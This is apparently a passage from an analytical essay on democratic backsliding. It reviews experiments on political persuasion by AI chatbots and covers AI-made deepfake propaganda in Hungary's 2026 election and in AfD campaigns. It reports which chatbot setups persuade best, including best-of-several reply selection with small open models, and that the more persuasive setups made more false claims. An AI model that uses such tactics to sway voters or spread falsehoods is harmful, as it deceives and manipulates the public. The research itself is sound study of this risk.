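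Another treatment used fear to defend democracy, with a video of unrest and police repression in countries such as Venezuela and Turkey, followed by scenes from the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The video reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points, almost as much as the correction did. But it increased support for political violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans, many of whom regarded the attack as a legitimate protest.

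Some voters do not see undemocratic behaviour by their own party as undemocratic. *Perceived Democraticness of Parties From Citizens’ Perspectives* studied Canadians' reactions to the 2022 trucker convoy, a protest against pandemic rules that blockaded central Ottawa. When the researchers reminded people of their own party's undemocratic behaviour during the convoy, they did not rate that party as any less democratic. People with strong opinions about the convoy did lower their rating of an opposing party after a similar reminder, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

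Voters may also mean different things by democracy. PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?* describes an experiment in Poland, where the Law and Justice party had taken control of much of the judiciary after 2015. How much people punished undemocratic candidates depended partly on what they thought democracy was. A Pole who thinks democracy means majority rule may see a purge of judges as democratic. Telling that voter that the opposition is harmless would not address the reason for approving of the purge.

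### Leaders who act first

The American political scientist Larry Bartels thinks these studies are wrong to start with the voter. In *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), he examined about two decades of European surveys and found no general collapse of trust or support for democracy, and no large rise in populist feeling. Far-right parties had won votes by drawing on long-standing attitudes.

Bartels's main cases are Hungary and Poland. In 2010, Hungarians voted out a Socialist government discredited by an economic crisis and by its prime minister's leaked admission that he had lied to them. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won just over half the vote, which the electoral system turned into two thirds of the seats, enough to write a new constitution alone. Poland's Law and Justice won a majority of seats in 2015 with less than 38% of the vote. Bartels argues that neither electorate had asked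 for an attack on the courts, and that the leaders acted because they saw an opportunity.

*Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* (2024), a study of 12 countries, similarly puts more blame on the failure to restrain ambitious leaders than on economic disappointment. It finds that the common explanation, that voters turn against democracy because it has failed to give them a decent standard of living, fits only some of the cases.

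Leaders can apparently reduce voters' tolerance as well as exploit it. In experiments in the preprint *Electoral Dynamics of Constitutional Hardball*, partisans became less supportive of legal tactics that violate democratic norms when their own leaders objected to the tactics. Voelkel and colleagues also found that support for undemocratic practices fell slightly, by about 2 points, after people watched two rival candidates for governor of Utah promise to accept the result of their election.

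The public still matters in Bartels's account. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Why do Americans accept democratic backsliding?*, he discussed his earlier research, which found that large numbers of Republicans were prepared to accept antidemocratic measures. Ethnic antagonism explained this better than loyalty to Trump did. But *Uncommon and nonpartisan* finds that large, stable majorities in both parties oppose violations of democratic norms. A minority will therefore approve when a leader violates these norms, and a much larger group will disapprove but vote for him anyway.

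Bartels explains why an attack on democracy begins, while Graham and Svolik explain why voters do not stop it. The two accounts conflict over whether fear of opponents causes backsliding or is something leaders create to excuse it. The correction experiments show that beliefs about opponents can change what people are willing to do, but not where those beliefs came from. Since the public on each side is far more committed to democracy than the other side thinks, leaders and the media are the most likely source.

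### Unequal countries

Leaders everywhere have ambitions, so those ambitions alone cannot explain why some countries are more vulnerable than others. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes, in *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (2025), compared many countries and found that income inequality was one of the best predictors of where democracy eroded. Very unequal democracies were at risk even if they were wealthy and old. Between the world wars, by contrast, the older democracies survived.

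Inequality could make P in the voter's calculation larger, because an election decides more if the parties stand for rich and poor. It could also make C smaller, because people who think the system has always served the rich may see less to lose when a leader attacks judges or journalists. A comparison of countries cannot tell these explanations apart or rule out that something else, such as weak institutions, causes both the inequality and the erosion of democracy.

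Inequality also changes slowly, so it is a better guide to which countries are vulnerable than to when a crisis will come. Hungary and Poland were not especially unequal when their governments began to take over the courts, and they fit Bartels's explanation better.

### Why this route needs no mass movement

According to *Polarization versus Democracy*, subversion by elected leaders has become the most common way for democracies to break down since the end of the Cold War. The Nazis had to win over millions of new voters and build a private army, but an elected government already commands the police and often controls the public broadcaster. Its supporters need only vote for it again.

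Propaganda is also easier for a government that is weakening the courts than it was for the Nazis. Persuading a Social Democrat to become a Nazi meant changing his view of the world, while such a government only has to keep its own voters convinced that the opposition would be worse, which most of them already suspect. It does not even have to hide what it is doing if it can present each step as self-defence.

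But the breaches happen while elections continue, and voters can still react. In *Voting Against Autocracy*, Svolik (2023) distinguishes three ways a government can lose support after a breach: its voters switch sides, they stay at home, or the breach provokes a backlash. In March 2019 the opposition candidate Ekrem İmamoğlu won Istanbul's mayoral election by fewer than 14,000 votes. The electoral authorities annulled the result under pressure from Erdoğan's party, and İmamoğlu won the rerun by about 800,000. Even so, backsliding in Turkey continued, and the authorities jailed him in March 2025.

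This tolerance also has limits that a 1930s-style movement would run into. Graham and Svolik deliberately tested modest breaches, such as redrawing electoral districts, rather than an open turn to dictatorship. In the untreated group of Voelkel and colleagues' study, willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates from one's own party averaged 52.5 out of 100, while support for partisan violence averaged 10.8. Voters who would forgive a leader for ignoring a court might well desert him if he sent squads to attack his opponents, though none of these experiments tested this.

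## Experiments on persuasion by AI

Researchers who study persuasion by AI recruit people online, randomly choose who talks to a persuasive chatbot, and measure opinions a few minutes later. Hitler's audiences were not chosen at random, so researchers have had to compare the towns where he spoke with similar towns he did not visit. The AI experiments therefore give much more precise results than any evidence from the 1930s, but they mostly measure effects on people who were paid to take part.

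### How the experiments work

In the standard design, people first rate a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Most of them then have a text conversation with an AI model whose instructions are to move them towards one side. A randomly chosen control group chats with a model about something non-political, or has no conversation at all. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers calculate:

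persuasion effect = average rating after the persuasive chat − average rating in the control group

If the treatment and control groups both start at 50, and the treatment group finishes at 60 and the control group at 51, the effect is 9 points. The control group's one-point rise is subtracted because people often answer a little differently when they see the same question twice, even when nothing has persuaded them.

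An effect of 9 points can result from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. Some experiments therefore count the share of people who support a policy, and their results are in ordinary percentage points.

### From articles to conversations

Early research tested text written by AI. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write others on the same topics. They surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandist's main claim. Agreement was 43.5% among readers of the GPT-3 articles and 47.4% among readers of the originals. When a person improved the instructions and picked the best of three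 articles, agreement among readers of the AI version was 52.7%, higher than for the originals.

These are big effects, but few Americans can have had firm views on the claims. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. A reader who agreed with this had accepted a false claim, which is a much smaller change than switching political sides.

AI is more persuasive in conversation than in a static message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. On average, the chats lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear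 advantage for interactive messages in the United States, but the British study was much larger and is probably the better guide.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one of about the same size | 3.5 points |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive of several possible replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
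| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with simply being persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 points |

Personalisation had a surprisingly small effect, given how many people worry about AI that tailors propaganda to each voter. In some versions the model knew the person's age, gender, party and reasons for their opinion, but this never added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring either. This is only mildly reassuring, because a propagandist can do nearly as well without collecting data on anyone.

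Choosing among replies raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the earlier version of GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, so a group that commercial chatbots refused to help could build a persuasive chatbot of its own.

The more persuasive versions were generally less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims and found that 81% were mostly accurate. When they told the later version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were mostly accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

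The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model may make false claims because it has to produce many facts and runs out of good ones.

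### Candidates and campaign advertisements

People usually hold a preference for a candidate more firmly than an opinion on a single policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change candidate preferences, with experiments around the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Vargiu and Nai report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model favoured rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

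The models moved opponents more than supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, Rand suggests that the American shift was smaller because Americans already knew a lot about both candidates, whereas Canadian campaigns are short and voters start with less information. If he is right, opinions of a new party should be easier to move than opinions of an established one, which the party and its opponents could exploit equally easily.

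The models had instructions to stay factual, and most of their claims were accurate. In all three countries, however, models promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI with the advertisements that campaigns actually use. Across two experiments with 19,145 Americans, they tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The first experiment produced these changes in the share of people who took the intended side:

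| Position | Campaign advertisement | AI conversation |
|---|---|---|
| For letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees | 13.5 points | 20.3 points |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 5.9 points | 13.6 points |

The figure for advertisements about the minimum wage is less reliable because it comes from an earlier study and the researchers had to adjust it for differences between the two groups of participants. The AI also had more time than the advertisements, which lasted 30 to 60 seconds. A typical chat lasted seven turns, in which the model wrote about 600 words.

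The advertisements' results suggest that all these numbers may overstate persuasion in real life. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of real political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, yet an advertisement in this experiment moved opinion by 13.5. Votes are harder to change than opinions about college fees, and outside a survey people ignore advertisements or hear the other side's. The AI was about one and a half times as persuasive as the immigration advertisement, so if both effects shrank by the same proportion in real life, the AI's would also be very small.

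Chen and colleagues also found that instructions to use facts and evidence made Claude and Grok models somewhat more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers did not produce larger changes of opinion. The two teams tested mostly different models, so the value of these instructions may depend on the model.

### Debaters and canvassers

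Campaigns can already hire skilled people to talk to voters, so how AI compares with them also matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models compete with several groups of human persuaders on ten British policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine.

| Persuader | Effect on opinion |
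|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 to 14 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points, and in a separate experiment it beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. Of those who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on which group that person came from.

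For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also reopen their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any stage. Afterwards they used more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write shorter messages and reply more slowly. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

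The AI's advantage in these experiments therefore seems to come mainly from making more claims. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

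Speed would matter less in other settings. Everyone in these experiments was typing to a stranger, and the researchers acknowledge that AI may have no advantage over someone the listener knows and trusts. Such people mattered a great deal to the Nazis, as with the man who changed his mind about the party because a respected colleague was a local leader.

### From opinions to actions

A movement needs people to act, but until recently almost all this research measured opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions for causes such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and better treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The conversations, which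 took about seven minutes, increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies:

| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| A combination, with the model choosing what to use | 23.7 points |
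| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 points |
| Emotional appeals; identity; anticipated regret; the impact of one person's action | Between 16.2 and 20.6 points |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing their opinion of a petition but the worst for getting them to sign it. It was still nearly as effective as the others at getting signatures, and the choice of strategy affected signing much less than opinions.

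Emotional appeals also increased petition signing, but they did not stand out from the other strategies. In the election experiments, the models used emotional appeals less than facts, and Vargiu and Nai report that these appeals were also less persuasive. This evidence is weaker than the petition result because the models chose when to use emotional appeals and may have done so in conversations that were already going badly. Neither result supports the idea that emotion is the key to AI propaganda. They are also poor evidence about fear, since the emotional strategy in the petition experiment relied on empathy and moral outrage, and affective intelligence theory treats outrage as closer to anger than to fear.

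The most important result for a political movement is that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported it. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it needs a proper test. They did check whether supporters' opinions had failed to move only because they were already near the top of the scale, and found that this did not explain the difference.

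AI can also persuade people to give small amounts of money to charity. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The experts were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

### What a movement would gain

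If AI mainly mobilises people who already agree, it helps a movement more when the movement has more sympathisers. Suppose that a chatbot could get an extra 10% of a movement's sympathisers to join and had no effect on anyone else. A movement with the sympathy of 3% of adults would gain 0.3% of the adult population as members, while one with the sympathy of 30% would gain 3%. On these invented numbers, the chatbot would have brought the Nazis few members in 1928, when they had few voters, and many more in 1932.

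An elected government that is weakening democracy is in an even better position, because it already has millions of supporters. Similarly, in interwar Hamburg, Nazi marches gained the party votes where it was already strong and seem to have lost it votes elsewhere.

A small movement has to win people over before it can mobilise them. AI might do both, first changing people's opinions and later asking them to act, but the change in opinion fades. When the researchers contacted participants in the debater and canvasser experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A movement would therefore have to follow up quickly or keep talking to the same people, and none of these studies tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

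A signature can be useful to an organisation even after the signer no longer feels strongly about the issue, because the organisation keeps the email address. It can then invite the signer to a meeting, where other people may persuade them to get more involved. Arendt thought the Nazis used front organisations in a similar way.

None of these experiments tested recruitment to a fascist or other extremist movement. The petitions came from well-known charities and campaign groups, and signing one against child poverty carries little social risk. Joining a party that neighbours despise is much harder, and marching or fighting for it is harder still. Hackenburg and colleagues mention other research in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, so it can make fringe ideas more convincing, but believing a conspiracy theory is a much smaller step than joining an extremist movement.

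### Paid attention and warnings

People in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics for money. Outside a survey, people can leave the conversation. The conversations with expert persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time to argue about policy with a stranger.

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described campaign conversations to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants found a conversation less acceptable, and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, if the campaigner was an AI. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it. But mentioning AI did not clearly make them less willing to take part. The descriptions disclosed who was talking and why, which a propagandist would have good reason to hide.

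Warning people that an AI is biased can make it less persuasive, at least for a while. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT argued against their view, and some participants first read that the model was biased against their party. The strongest version of this warning reduced the change in opinion by 28%, with an uncertainty range of 16% to 40%. People who read it wrote more and argued back more.

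A more general warning may work better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may present only one side. This warning reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about half. Adding which side the AI would take made no clear difference. The two studies covered different topics, so the gap between 28% and about half may have little to do with the wording of the warnings.

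Knowing that a model is foreign does not seem to make people harder to persuade. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that a model was equally persuasive whether people were told it came from an American or a Chinese company before they discussed a topic such as government surveillance with it.

Participants in both warning studies read the warning immediately before the conversation. In real life, someone would have to deliver it at the right moment to people who may not know they are talking to a machine. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but many shifted their views anyway.

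Warning people that a chatbot is biased can also help a propagandist. The model in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was correcting mistakes, so the warning protected false beliefs. Politicians who tell their supporters that chatbots favour the other side may make it harder for a chatbot to correct those politicians' false claims.

### Exposure

Even a very persuasive chatbot has little effect on a country if few people talk to it. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that researchers focus too much on how persuasive a message is and too little on how many people see it. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

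A simple formula shows why this matters:

average shift across the electorate = share of voters reached × shift among those reached × share of the shift that lasts

The numbers in this table are invented, except that the last column but one uses the measured decay of about 85% over five to ten months in the third row:

| Message | Voters reached | Shift among them | Share that lasts | Average shift |
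|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 2% | 10 points | 50% | 0.1 points |
| AI conversation, twice as persuasive | 2% | 20 points | 50% | 0.2 points |
| AI conversation, several months later | 2% | 10 points | 15% | 0.03 points |
| Ordinary message | 50% | 0.2 points | 100% | 0.1 points |
| AI conversation with the reach of the ordinary message | 50% | 10 points | 50% | 2.5 points |

The AI conversation in the first row is initially 50 times as persuasive as the ordinary message, but both have the same effect on the electorate. Doubling the conversation's persuasiveness adds a tenth of a point to that effect, while reaching half the voters adds 2.4 points, which could decide a close election if opinions turned into votes.

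An average across the electorate can hide a change that matters to a movement, because a movement does not need the support of most people. Suppose a country has 50 million voters and 2% of them, or one million people, are sympathisers. If conversations with AI got an extra 10% of those sympathisers to act, 100,000 more people would take part. That number would matter more to a party that needs members than to one that needs a majority. It would be much lower for anything harder than signing a petition.

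Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that controlled one of these chatbots, or a government that controlled the company, would already have an audience for its propaganda. Other propagandists have to find theirs on social media or by text message, where people can ignore an AI as easily as they ignore a person.

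## AI propaganda in recent election campaigns

In the year before Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026, the governing party, Fidesz, and its allies posted many AI-made videos on Facebook that depicted war and foreign plots and portrayed the opposition leader as unhinged. Viktor Orbán had been prime minister for 16 years, and a large network of government-controlled media repeated his messages, but he lost badly. According to Political Capital, a think tank in Budapest, Péter Magyar's TISZA party won 55.8% of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz won 36.3% and 52 seats.

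An elected government with millions of supporters should be in the best position to use AI propaganda, yet this one lost the election. Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026) catalogued its videos for Political Capital in *Synthetic Influence*. They know of no other EU country where a government has spread deepfakes (realistic AI imitations of people and events) on this scale.

### The Hungarian videos

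Fidesz published some of the videos under its own name. The largest audiences went to the National Resistance Movement (NEM), a campaign group with a founder who stood as a candidate on the Fidesz list. The last column of this table is an interpretation, because nobody measured what viewers felt:

| Video | Publisher | Plays | Likely appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl waits for her father, whose captors execute him in a war | Fidesz; its Budapest branch | 818,000; 700,000 | Fear |
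| Magyar and a colleague drag a young man from his home into the army | NEM | 10 million | Fear, with someone to blame |
| A "TISZA Santa Claus" brings harmful gifts to every generation of a family | NEM | 17 million | Fear of losing income |
| The president of the European Commission phones Magyar with orders | Orbán; NEM | 1.8 million; 3.7 million | Anger at a traitor |
| Magyar mutters in a straitjacket | NEM | 7.4 million | Contempt |
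| Hungarians living abroad say they will vote for Orbán, then laugh | Ellenszél, an outlet linked to a small opposition party | 141,000 to 330,000 each | Anger at postal voters |

The execution video became famous abroad, but it had far fewer plays than the other videos from the government's side. Fidesz paired the frightening video with text arguing that the EU wanted to send troops to Ukraine, that Magyar could not refuse, and that only Fidesz would keep Hungarians out of the war.

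Two Facebook pages of unknown ownership, "Not Our War" and "Not Our Path", appealed more purely to fear, showing the horrors of war without the full story about Magyar. Together they ran 473 advertisements, all aimed at the constituency where the justice minister was standing.

Most of this content probably fooled few people. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary*, a briefing from a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, judged most of the government side's AI material easy to recognise. Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking site, did not even fact-check the war video or the phone call. Two of its journalists, Fülöp and Teczár (2026), argue in *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick* that such videos work as illustrations that stir emotion. They think the opposition outlet's videos could arouse hatred of postal voters even in people who knew the interviews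 were fake.

In October 2025 the campaign director of Fidesz, then Hungary's ruling party, posted a realistic AI-generated video in which Péter Magyar, the leader of the opposition party TISZA, appeared to announce pension cuts. Other people associated with TISZA had made the statements, but Magyar had not. The video had about 500,000 views, and Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint.

Some of the most useful falsehoods didn't require AI. A TISZA politician, Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, said that Hungary's situation did not call for bringing back conscription. Fidesz's youth wing cut off the start of his sentence, so he seemed to say the opposite. NEM then put the clip into the AI video of the young man's abduction, and the government repeated the false quotation in a pamphlet for pensioners.

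The play counts exaggerate how many people saw the videos. A NEM cartoon had 28 million plays in a country with 8.1 million registered voters. The Santa Claus video had 17 million plays, but Meta's records of the video's advertisements show that it reached at least 1.9 million different people. If the true number was close to that, there were about nine plays per viewer. Neither figure shows whether viewers watched to the end or already agreed with the message.

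### What voters said about AI videos

The polling company Medián surveyed 1,000 adults by telephone for Political Capital on 23–26 March 2026, less than three weeks before the vote. Demény and colleagues report that 73% had seen political videos on social media that they believed to be AI-made or manipulated. Of these, 52% had at some point been unsure whether a video was real. Some 37% had believed a video and later learned that it was fake.

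In Political Capital's later report, the 37% is a share of the people who had come across such content, which would make it about 27% of all adults. It refers to being fooled at least once, not to believing any particular Fidesz video. It leaves out people who were fooled and never found out, so the true share could be higher.

Among TISZA supporters, 88% said they had seen AI videos, compared with 53% of Fidesz supporters. Fidesz voters may have spent less time on social media, since older and less educated people also reported fewer encounters. But the question covered only videos that people *believed* to be AI-made, so anyone who mistook a fake for real footage would not have counted it. Fidesz supporters also rated their own ability to spot fakes at 3.2 out of 5, while TISZA supporters rated theirs above 4. The survey does not show whether Fidesz supporters saw fewer AI videos or, more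 worryingly, recognised fewer of them.

Ninety per cent of respondents found the political use of such videos entirely unacceptable, and only 3% found it even somewhat acceptable. Telex's *Eight out of ten Hungarians consider campaign videos made with AI election fraud* (2025) reported an earlier poll in which 81% thought that deceiving people with fake videos was election fraud, including 69% of Fidesz voters.

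Political Capital treats this disapproval as a sign that the videos were unlikely to work, but people can object to a message and still remember it. More than a third of those who cast a party-list vote in Hungary chose Fidesz, and many of them must have disapproved of its methods. Like the American voters who recognise a breach of democratic rules and forgive it, they may find a video unacceptable without changing parties.

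### The fear of war fell

Surveys on the threat of war are better evidence that the campaign's main message failed. Political Capital cites polling by Policy Solutions, another Hungarian research institute, in which the share of people who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. Over the same period, Fidesz depicted that threat more and more graphically.

Fear might have fallen further without the videos, so the fall does not prove that they had no effect. The question also differs from Fidesz's claim that war would come if TISZA won. A loyal voter could have felt safe in March because Orbán was still in office.

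Political Capital's own survey asked about a claim closer to the campaign's message, that Kyiv and the West wanted to pull Hungary into the fighting. It found that 78% of government supporters accepted the claim, but 62% of the population rejected it. In the last week of the campaign, an explosive device was found near a gas pipeline in Serbia, which gave Fidesz a real event to point to. Medián found that 59% of Fidesz voters thought it a serious threat and 18% a politically motivated provocation. Most undecided voters thought someone had staged it.

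Fear of war had worked for Fidesz in Hungary's 2022 election. In an interview by Teczár (2026), *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*, Political Capital's director Péter Krekó says that more than half of voters in 2022 believed an opposition government would send men to the front. Russia had invaded Ukraine only weeks before that vote, so Fidesz did not need AI videos to make war seem close. By 2026 the war had lasted four years and Hungary was still not in it. Ágnes Urbán, head of the media research group Mérték, adds in the same interview that fear cannot be intensified beyond a certain level.

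### Why Fidesz lost

Researchers have offered at least five explanations for the defeat: distrust of government propaganda, a credible challenger, advance warnings, living standards and a ban on paid political advertisements. The order of events helps to evaluate them.

TISZA won 30% of the vote in the 2024 European election, three months after it was formed. In a Medián poll of June 2025, 53% thought Magyar would be a competent prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán, and more people expected TISZA to win than Fidesz. The AI videos that Demény and colleagues catalogued date from October 2025 onwards, about when Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU. A backlash against the videos or the loss of advertising could have made Fidesz's defeat larger, but the party was already in trouble before either happened.

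The videos may even have been a result of that trouble. According to Political Capital, Fidesz first campaigned on its record and on pre-election handouts, then focused on fear when it found that these did not change people's minds. If parties turn to extreme propaganda when they are losing, a simple comparison of elections would make the propaganda look harmful to the parties that use it.

Living standards may also explain the timing of Fidesz's defeat. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, notes that Fidesz kept its support largely through family benefits and controls on energy prices, until the economy deteriorated after 2022. In a pre-election poll reported by DW, TISZA supporters named corruption and governance (31%), public services (18%) and the cost of living (17%) as the country's most important issues. The think tank that ran the poll had predicted in ECFR's *Why Orban and Hungary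 are not one and the same* that a defeat would be due largely to economic policy and corruption. That prediction deserves some extra weight because its author did not yet know the result.

Urbán now thinks she overestimated the propaganda's effect, after forecasts based on economic data proved accurate. Krekó is warier of economic explanations because he knows of many cases where political argument outweighed the economy. The two accounts are compatible. Voters who were unhappy with hospitals and prices still needed someone to vote for, and for over a decade Fidesz had benefited from a widespread belief that no other party could govern.

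The advertising ban probably mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first looks. In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz and its allies spent €9.2 million on Google and Meta, or roughly €1 million a month. This was 87% of all political advertising on those platforms in Hungary. EDMO found that NEM spent at least €62,000 in the month after the ban on advertisements that Meta failed to recognise as political or removed too late. AI may have helped NEM evade the ban, since a cartoon or an allegory is harder for a filter to classify than a politician making a speech. Other Fidesz allies were also evading the ban, so the total drop in spending is unknown.

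With fewer advertisements, Fidesz had to compete for attention, and did so poorly. It published two to three times as much as TISZA on some platforms, but Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts drew 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. Fidesz also tried to organise its supporters online. Euronews (2026) reports that two Facebook groups backed by the party ran more than 4,000 advertisements to recruit members, whom they would tell which posts to like and share. The groups' own posts got little engagement.

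Urbán considers the ban extremely important, but Krekó doubts that more advertising would necessarily have persuaded anyone. In 2024, Fidesz spent more online than any other party in Europe and still did worse than it expected.

Advance warnings have the least evidence behind them. Magyar often told voters which smear to expect before it appeared, and journalists and researchers publicised Russian plans to help Orbán. Political Capital calls this immunisation. In experiments, warnings weaken persuasion by chatbots, at least when people read them immediately beforehand. But in Hungary, the Russian stories that Lakmusz examined reached 100,000 users at most, and even pro-government media ignored them, so they might have failed without any warning. Political Capital also issued some of the warnings, so it is not a neutral judge of how well they worked.

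Distrust of propaganda probably grew. Krekó dates the growth to a scandal in which the president, an Orbán ally, pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse. Urbán suggests that researchers paid too much attention to the people propaganda convinced and too little to those it drove into politics on the other side. Nazi marches through hostile parts of Hamburg had a similar effect, but nobody has measured whether propaganda did this in Hungary.

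The propaganda may also have harmed Fidesz by misleading its own leaders. Pollsters close to the government kept reporting that the party was ahead, and the leaders seem to have believed them. A Fidesz politician admitted afterwards, "We deceived ourselves."

A credible challenger and falling living standards are therefore the most plausible explanations for the defeat, because both came before the AI campaign and the advertising ban. One election cannot show how much each contributed. Fülöp and Teczár call any attempt to attribute the result to disinformation, or to its failure, "empirically unprovable".

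### The AfD and Saxony-Anhalt

The result was the opposite in Germany, where an opposition party, Alternative for Germany (AfD), used AI images and videos heavily in its campaign for the February 2025 federal election. Many of its posts presented immigrants as criminals and contrasted them with idealised blond, blue-eyed Germans. Alice Weidel, the party's co-leader, shared an AI video and asked in the caption whether people remembered how beautiful Germany used to be. Demény and colleagues count more than 730,000 views of the video.

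These posts seem to appeal to anger and nostalgia at least as much as to fear. They blame a particular group and promise to restore a lost country. A promise of national rebirth was also central to interwar fascism, but nostalgia for an imagined Germany does not make a party fascist.

The AfD published AI-generated material openly. Separately, a Russian-backed operation used about 700 fake social media profiles to spread AI-generated images and videos attacking Friedrich Merz, the conservative candidate for chancellor. Both probably helped the AfD, but they call for different remedies. Voters can hold a party responsible for what it posts, and a court can impose financial penalties. When the profiles are fake, someone first has to find out who runs them.

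On 6 September 2026 the AfD won 43.8% of the vote in the eastern German state of Saxony-Anhalt, news.de's *Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* reports. This was up from 20.8% in 2021, but the party narrowly missed a majority of seats. State authorities classify the party there as right-wing extremist.

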